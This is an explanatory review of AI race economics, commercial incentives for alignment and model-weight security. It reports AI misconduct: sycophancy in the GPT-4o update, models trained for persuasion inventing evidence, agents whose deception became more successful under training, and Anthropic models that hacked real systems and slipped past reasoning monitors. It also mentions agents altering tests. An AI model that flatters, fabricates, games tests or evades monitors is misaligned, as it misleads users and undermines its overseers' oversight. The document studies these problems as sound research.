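
*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't restart once they have stopped. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But if they are only moderately confident that their rivals are rational, learning this sooner can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first.

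*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between safety and getting first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

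Gan's results mostly agree. Two racing labs would use 11% of their compute for capability research and face a 53% risk, while four would use 95% and face an 81% risk. The models differ more on how one firm's caution affects its rivals. According to UChicago News, if a firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up if one lab holds back slightly and the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

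Changing the price of computing power has less predictable effects. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that higher prices make evenly matched developers safer only if performance scales faster with resources than safety does. Subsidising a developer usually helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more so. A government that wanted to favour the most careful lab would therefore need to know how much more careful that lab was.

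### When competition raises safety spending

In Tsoy's model, businesses that build on the same provider's AI model spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. For example, a travel agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad legal advice.

When a business reduces its accident costs, part of its gain comes from its rivals' losses. By Tsoy's formulas, if three businesses sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), one that reduces its accident costs gains about 1.7 times as much as the whole industry does.

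Racing labs also gain at each other's expense, but they do so by being fast, and precautions slow them down. Tsoy, by contrast, assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes, which hurt everyone, and considers harms such as chatbot accidents, which hurt the business responsible and so give it a reason to prevent the next one.

A lab corresponds to the provider in the model, which may invest too little in safety because it gains from safety only through its fees. The main version of the model has only one provider, so it can't show how competition between labs would affect safety. Competition between the provider's customers doesn't always help, since it can reduce their profits so much that total safety investment falls.

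### Experiments with racing games

People don't always behave like the players in an economic model. Earlier experiments on contests found that participants often take more risks when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. Few of these experiments involved a repeated race in which risky choices bring faster progress.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people compete in a simulated AI race. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and this risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen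 Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most consistent was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high in these cases, other things being equal. This fits the idea that people match a rival's recklessness.

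The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

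The design also limits what the experiment can show about labs. Every player had a competitor, so there was no comparison group of players developing alone. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment didn't test whether people neglect harm to others. Unlike the players, a lab's board has lawyers, investors and months to decide.

Language models aren't a good substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up using AI models, the models differed in how they responded to risk and to their opponents. A model could recall the rules and still lose track of the state of the race, and switching to an equivalent description of the game could change how it played. The findings are exploratory and concern the behaviour of AI models more than the incentives of the companies that make them.

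### Could better security encourage racing?

Protecting model weights could arguably make a race worse. If a rival can easily steal the winner's model, the winner's lead won't last long, so winning is worth less and losing does less damage. Better security makes the lead last longer, which gives every lab a stronger reason to try to win.

Several models support part of this argument. If a head start counted for half as much in Gan's model, labs would cut their research share from 50% to 8%, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears the full hazard its research adds, so all slow to the pace of the common rule. Routine theft might have a similar but smaller effect.

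But theft resembles open source only loosely, because it happens late, benefits only the thief and leaves the thief's own research secret. Gan's result also requires every lab to work from one shared frontier, and it does not account for foreign rivals that could use the published findings. A theft that brings in another serious competitor could speed up the race, as adding a fourth lab does in the same model.

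A secure lead can also let the leader be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' version with public information, a leader that is 0.6 ahead of a very hostile rival chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of a disaster is 40%. If a theft halves the lead, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of a disaster rises to 70%. Security thus helps once a team is clearly ahead, but before then it encourages teams to race by making the prize larger.

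The argument seems to apply better to countries than to companies. American labs compete with each other for customers, and a foreign intelligence service that quietly copies one lab's weights may hardly affect that competition. Better protection against spies would then add little to the commercial reward for being first. A government that expected military advantages from AI might respond more strongly to better protection, because it would care whether a rival state had a copy.

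Security and secrecy also affect cooperation differently. Labs or countries that agree to slow down need to know how capable each other's models are, but they don't need each other's weights. Theft would undermine such an agreement by letting an outsider catch up while the members held back. The racing argument is therefore a reason to combine better security with some way of verifying capabilities, and only a weak reason to leave weights exposed.

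### Security budgets in a race

Most of these models are about speed or safety effort in general, and none includes a separate security budget. In Gan's model, the catastrophe comes from misaligned AI rather than theft. The safety level in *Racing to the Precipice* could include security, but only security that slows a team down.

A close race gives a lab a reason to drop security measures that delay releases, such as approval rules for researchers. Other measures, such as more guards or better monitoring of a data centre, may cost money without delaying a release much. A lab with large revenues could buy these even in a fast race, so the models give little reason to expect competition to discourage this spending.

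Competition could increase spending on security even while it discourages caution, because a lab that expects to win a large prize has more to lose if a rival steals its research. To find out which effect is larger, a model would need to let security spending change the chance of theft, and let theft change both the rival's position and the harm to outsiders. It would also need real figures for how much time each security measure takes and how much of its lead a lab loses when its AI model is stolen.

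## Which kinds of alignment the market rewards: experiments and product records

Models of races between AI labs usually treat safety as a single quantity that slows a lab down. Alignment doesn't fit that description well, because some kinds of alignment help sell the product, while customers overlook some alignment faults and even enjoy others.

A product metric is a measure that a company optimises because it tracks sales, usage or user ratings. Alignment becomes a product metric when a lab judges a model's behaviour by how much users like the model.

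### How user ratings get into a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. The process is a loop:

1. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on good answers written by people or by existing models.
2. The model writes answers to many prompts. Reward signals, which are numerical scores, rate each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it.
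3. Training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step is called reinforcement learning.
4. A small group of users tries the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings, choices and patterns of use.
5. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the model. Its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can then serve as a reward signal for the next update.

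User approval therefore counts twice, once in training and again in the decision to release.

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan and, to use invented numbers, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the lab's main quality signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total score and user approval 20%, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If user approval rises to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Training then favours flattery, although nobody at the lab decided that it should.

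### What buyers notice

The table sorts some common faults by when a user would notice them and who bears the harm.

| Fault | When the user would notice | Who bears the harm | Commercial reason to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an instruction | At once | The user | Strong |
| Writing code that doesn't work | Within hours or days | The user | Strong |
| Inventing a plausible detail | Only if somebody checks | The user and anyone who relies on the answer | Moderate for experts, weak for others |
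| Flattery | Often never, because it feels like good service | The user, later, and people the user deals with | Weak, and possibly a reason to keep it |
| Dangerous behaviour in rare conditions | Usually never | Mostly outsiders | Very weak |

Rare faults can do a lot of harm without affecting any one customer's choice. For example, a customer who has 200 conversations a month would meet a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations about once in 42 years. At a lab that handles 100 million conversations a day, the same fault would occur 1,000 times a day. The lab is much better placed than its customers to find such a fault, but it has to look for it, and fixing it will barely change the average rating.

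### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By the company's own account, the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

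OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, even though the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The standard tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

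The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly used those results to track overall progress.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company reversed an update that had looked popular within days, though no law required it to. This is good evidence that labs will correct a fault once it becomes conspicuous. It also suggests that misjudgment played a large part, because OpenAI had little to gain from a product that embarrassed it.

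OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user data looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and announce even small updates. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should be a better measure, since people may come to regret advice they enjoyed, but it still measures what the user wants and leaves out anyone else the advice affects.

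Models kept flattering users afterwards. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. This last result is an industry average, so it can't show whether OpenAI kept its promises.

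### Do users want to be flattered?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

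The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who talked to the endorsing AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

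In the study, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The person who doesn't get an apology is not the lab's customer, so this is a small externality.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Their experiments can't fully support this conclusion because they included no neutral AI for comparison. People may well prefer praise to condemnation but like an impartial adviser more than either.

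*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI alongside a sycophantic one and one that challenged the user's views. In the study, 500 people talked briefly to all three, which were unlabelled, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. These participants tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective.

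The harm in this research took longer to appear. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, participants who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one. The difference was small (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and the sycophantic AI's users didn't spend less time with other people. A user would have trouble tracing this change to a chatbot, and an A/B test lasting a few days would miss it.

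Conlon and Schwardmann found much less demand for flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers, some of them after talking to an AI. The ordinary version of the AI was already sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's first inclination, compared with 77% in a more sycophantic version. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, but this result was only marginally significant.

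These findings are compatible if people like a certain amount of flattery and current models already provide about that much. The difference in topics could also explain the results, since people may want more reassurance about a quarrel than about an investment. Either way, the lack of an upward trend since 2024 counts against the idea that competition is driving labs to make their models more flattering. Labs seem to have settled near the level that users like, which could still be higher than is good for users or for others.

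Advice from a flattering model can still be useful. In the same experiment, the ordinary AI brought people with opposite inclinations closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to push them apart. It also made people's answers more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. The more sycophantic AI brought people closer by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

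The users barely noticed that loss. They rated the more sycophantic version only 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale, but rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o. A lab that relied on such ratings would correctly see flattery as a flaw, but the effect is so small that a modest improvement elsewhere in the product could easily mask it.

### Training models to win customers and votes

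Studies of users can show what people reward. To find out what such rewards do to a model, researchers have to train one.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from real product descriptions, election statements from real candidate biographies, and social media posts from real news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two competing messages, and another AI model played 20 different people who commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In the version of the experiment shown here, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

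A separate AI model checked for false or harmful content. The win rates compare each trained model with its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and fault | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with the fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
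| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The faults usually became more common, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But most of the changes were small in absolute terms. In sales, for example, Llama made about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so success with an audience doesn't always require dishonesty.

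The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, so the trade-off was less neat than it looks there. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by life story, misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

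Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the ones it wrote before training in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the descriptions became more persuasive, but the participants only read them. The experiment didn't test whether buyers would ask for refunds after finding that a product differed from its description.

In one sales pitch, the trained model falsely described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A buyer could discover the error when the watch arrived. In a post about a bombing, the model changed the death toll from at least 78 to 80, which hardly any reader would notice. Repeat business should therefore discourage the first kind of falsehood much more than the second.

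The experiment also includes competition in every condition. A monopolist that trained its model to maximise sales might get the same result, so the findings are better evidence about the effects of optimising for approval than about the effects of rivalry between firms.

Stronger training has produced a larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. One model acted as prosecutor and tried to persuade another, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence supplied, so anything it made up was easy to identify. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward depended entirely on how far it moved the juror.

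The smaller of the two main models initially raised a juror's belief in conviction from 10% to 59% on average. After 100 rounds of training, it raised that belief to 96%, and the number of claims it invented rose from about one per case to more than six. The habit of inventing claims carried over to selling houses and giving nutritional advice, which had not been part of the training.

Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish a good argument from a lie. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by telling the model which methods were acceptable, training it on a few honest examples and penalising dishonest ones. Improving its ability to recognise fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. A lab can therefore reduce the problem, but someone has to define the fault, measure it and take on the work of penalising it,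 and tracking sales does not automatically accomplish any of this.

By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The training ran for half as many steps as in the Old Bailey study and adjusted only a small add-on to the model. The result still shows that a conflict of interest during training doesn't always produce measurable deception quickly. All three studies used models far smaller than those the leading labs sell, and none reproduced a lab's full training process, with its competing signals for honesty and safety.

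### Safety benchmarks that measured capability

Labs also publish scores on alignment tests, which could in principle show whether they invest in qualities that customers overlook. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such tests measured anything separate from general ability.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

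Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades conversations, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. By comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 68% with each other. A lab could therefore improve its "alignment" scores simply by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

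An improvement is still useful when the correlation is high, because a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes, but the lab would have made that improvement anyway to sell its product. In one argument the paper discusses, this is called "business alignment", meaning a good fit with what people want from tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. Such scores can't show whether a lab also pays for alignment work that has no commercial value.

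Later research has moved towards counting specific faults. Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model endorses bad behaviour, Conlon and Schwardmann counted one-sided arguments, and Wei and colleagues counted invented evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's study also supports the earlier warning. Users preferred the newer of its two models, but flattery across the industry had not declined since 2024, so ranking models only by popularity would have shown progress and missed the flattery.

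### The commercial case for alignment

There is a strong argument that the market has paid for much useful alignment work. An agent's value, for example, depends on whether its user can leave it unattended. If a coding agent deletes a database, or alters a test so that faulty code appears to pass, the customer is harmed and has strong reason to complain or switch to a competitor. Business customers have particularly good reasons to care, and in Tsoy's model they pay more for a safer AI.

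Some evidence supports this. In the Old Bailey experiment, the best combination of safeguards gave the small models about the same balance between persuasion and honesty as two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. So the commercial models already behaved very differently from models optimised purely for persuasion. Labs also turn down some business. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material through the company's paid service, the service rejected the job, though they found no similar restrictions on sales or social media content. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid harm to the public, a political scandal, or both.

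Evidence that customers punish agents for cheating is harder to find. None of these studies followed paying customers after an agent had deceived them. It is reasonable to infer from self-interest that customers would punish agents for damage they discover, especially if they can easily switch suppliers.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that market forces reinforce legal liability for accidents involving a company's own product, but provide too little discipline for catastrophes outside that category. It adds that because AI labs share a reputation, an AI disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt all of them. Each lab therefore has some reason to want the others to be careful, but a lab that prevents such a disaster gets only part of the benefit.

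Product safeguards can help in situations that customers never see. After several of its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic checked whether existing protections would have stopped them. The cyberattack filter on one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents. Another filter, which keeps its coding agent from taking dangerous actions, would have blocked two. But the tests ran without the cyber safeguards, as is standard. Commercial demand may help pay for a good safeguard without ensuring that the lab uses it internally.

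### When only the visible failures disappear

A lab that relies on complaints can also overestimate its progress. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model fails 100 times in a million conversations, and users notice 80 of the failures. If the lab trains against the complaints and removes 90% of the noticed failures, eight of those remain, along with the 20 that users missed. Complaints have fallen by 90% but failures by only 72%, and most of the remaining failures are hidden. In practice, fixing visible faults may also remove some hidden ones that have the same cause.

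Training could make the hidden faults worse if it rewards a model for getting away with them. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, training that rewarded honest outcomes reduced how often the agents lied. Training that graded the deception itself could make some lies more successful, without clearly changing how often the agents lied. A company that counted only the lies it caught might mistake this for an improvement.

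Anthropic had this sort of difficulty with the faults behind its test incidents. Its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and continued their tasks despite the risk of harm. The company had not learned from its pre-release checks how serious the problem was. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, so customer feedback would have been a poor way to find the problem.

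Anthropic worked on the problem anyway. In a simulated version of one incident, its Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company found that additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. This work counts against the view that labs fix only what customers can see, although the incidents were already public by then, which gave Anthropic a reputational reason to act. The remaining 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. One set of new monitors checked models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted its reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

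## How the security of model weights is graded

Customers can judge some of a model's behaviour, but they can't see how well its maker protects the weights. Specialists can grade that protection on a five-level scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a lab could probably stop. The scale covers only weight theft, so a lab could reach a high level and still be bad at preventing sabotage or controlling its own models.

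### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND groups the 38 attacks it lists into nine categories. Many of the attacks are familiar, such as guessing a password or breaking into outdated software. An attacker might also get a spy hired, tap a cable, pick up the radio signals that a computer gives off or take over the building by military force. A few attacks work only on AI, such as inferring the weights from a very large number of the model's answers.

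RAND found real cases of most of these attacks. It included the others if several experts knew of secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented considered the attack new but likely.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one class. The fourth class covers "standard" operations, and the leading states can each run more than 100 of these a year. The fifth covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. A lab may therefore need a higher level of security just because a government has come to value its models more.

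### How the experts scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six national security officials. It asked them to score each attack for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation by the best attackers in that class is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security.

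"Succeed" here means getting closer to the weights. A theft may take several such steps, so the scores don't give the probability of a theft.

The experts saw draft scores, objected to some and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred. RAND then used the scores to assign defences to security levels. If an attack scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the level meant to stop that class had to include a defence against it. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for state operations, so a company that thinks only about criminals could easily overlook them.

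RAND based all of this on expert judgment. It didn't build a system to its SL3 specification and hire people to break in, so its scale can't show how often SL3 security would stop a criminal gang. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A lab's claim to meet SL4 is therefore much harder to interpret than a claim to meet SL2.

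### What each level requires

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | A second step at login, a log of who opened the weights, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, break-in tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
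| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, special processors that protect weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody working alone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer fails. RAND offers the lists as guidance for security teams and doesn't certify anyone against them.

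Many of the stricter measures take advantage of how large the weights are. Researchers can't memorise a terabyte of numbers as they could a password, so a lab can let them use a model while limiting how much data they take out. For SL3, for example, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model.

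A thief could reduce this margin by using many accounts and compressing the weights. If the thief controlled 50 accounts, the maximum RAND suggests, copying the model would take 20 months. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut that to five months and might still leave a good model. RAND therefore advises labs to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. At SL4, the limit is in the hardware and covers every connection. If it allowed 5% of the weights' size to leave each year, as RAND suggests, copying the compressed weights would take five years.

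### Grading an invented lab

The lab in this table is fictional, but the requirements are RAND's.

| Area | What the lab does | Level | What the next level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sites | Two locked checkpoints on every route to the servers, hourly patrols, monthly searches for hidden devices | SL3 | No phones or laptops near the servers, and more guards |
| Employee access | 90 people can run code on the weights with limited output, 40 can use them in an isolated room and 15 can copy them. All have passed background checks | SL3 | Closer monitoring of everyone with direct access |
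| Suppliers | The security team reviews every supplier, but one contractor with weaker security can reach sensitive files | SL2 | Suppliers with such access must be as secure as the lab |
| Copies of the weights | Three well-guarded central copies, plus an encrypted one that a researcher made for a test and forgot. It opens with a password and a code from a phone | SL1 | Physical security keys for every copy, and regular searches for stray ones |

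Overall, this lab meets only SL1. RAND gives no scoring formula, but it warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. In this case, a thief could take the forgotten copy without having to get past the guards.

Real companies have made both of the lab's mistakes. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups that the company kept in a less secure system. The thieves who took customer data from the retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning company with access to Target's network.

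Suppose a thief would have a 20% chance of success through the forgotten copy, 3% through the contractor and 1% through the data centre, and would try only the easiest route. Doubling the number of guards would leave the risk at 20%, while deleting the forgotten copy would reduce it to 3%. In the Gordon-Loeb model, by contrast, every extra dollar lowers the risk a little.

If the lab deleted the file and searched regularly for others, it would reach SL2 in these four areas. It would reach SL3 in them if it also brought the contractor up to its own standard. To meet SL3 overall, it would still need the level's other measures, such as attack tests by an elite outside team.

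A low grade is therefore weak evidence that a lab spends too little on security. This lab has paid for much of SL3 but is graded SL1 because of a file it could delete at almost no cost. A lab that knew about the SL3 requirements and declined to pay for them would be a much better example of under-investment.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A spy may want a lab's algorithmic secrets more than its current model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's approach to these secrets. With the help of 20 experts, they identified 44 ways to steal them and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

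Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are small and exist in many places, including code, notes, chat messages and people's heads. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough that somebody could have leaked it in a phone call, which limits on outgoing data would not have prevented. The experts considered recruiting or tricking staff highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

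The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a complete method. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of good practice and add little work. At ISL4 and ISL5, a lab might have to put researchers in shielded rooms, vet them to government standards and restrict their travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than guarding weights does, because they affect so much of the working day.

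A lab can choose different levels for the two assets, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for ideas. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen idea is useful only to someone who can build on it, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a thief could save years of work.

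### A detailed standard for SL5

RAND only outlines SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit organisation, has begun to turn that outline into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with advice from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The requirements are meant to protect against an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state.

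The online edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls in 10 families, which add to an existing US government catalogue of security measures. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a lab has to plan these years ahead. The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

In the draft, a lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay within that network in "enclaves", each of which occupies a single site and runs only code the lab has tested and digitally signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails, provided the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out.

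The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. They have double-door entrances, almost no windows and no wireless devices, and nobody may be inside alone. Metal cabinets around the computers cut radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

The draft also requires chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or physically opens it. Current chips don't fully meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, relies partly on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers generally don't promise protection against physical attack. Chip designers need years to add such features, so a lab must ask for them before the design is final.

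Thiergart and colleagues leave some large problems open. Text or code from outside could contain hidden instructions that sabotage a model, and nobody can yet detect these reliably. Enclaves at different sites can't connect over a network, and large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives. That could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

The draft is mainly for labs that are close to automating their own research. At that point, a lab may earn more by using a model for internal research than by offering it to customers. An isolated copy can't serve the public, but giving up that revenue would then matter less to the lab. RAND assumed that a lab would need to offer its models online, which makes strong security much harder.

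### What high security costs

The earlier guesses of a third of a lab's budget and five years of research for the highest level are still the most specific estimates of the total cost. RAND says an SL4 lab should devote a "nonnegligible portion" of its annual budget to security, which is too vague to use as an estimate.

For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all employees, whichever is more. A lab with 4,000 employees would need 200 people. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, the team would cost $100 million a year. For SL4, RAND suggests about 100 people or more. The SL3 rule already requires more than that at any lab with over 2,000 employees, so RAND seems to have had smaller companies in mind.

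Lost time probably matters more to a lab than wages. At SL3, sensitive actions must wait for a security review, and researchers can't use many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work, because those tools read the weights directly. At SL4, any change to the software that handles the weights waits at least 24 hours so that several people can inspect it. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher there couldn't try out a line of code and immediately correct it. Under RAND's version of SL5, a broken service would stay down if the only quick repair required plugging in an outside device.

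The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, also considers delay a bigger drawback of security than the expense of staff and equipment. For example, a lab may take longer to solve a problem if fewer employees can see it. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Brundage estimated that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor.

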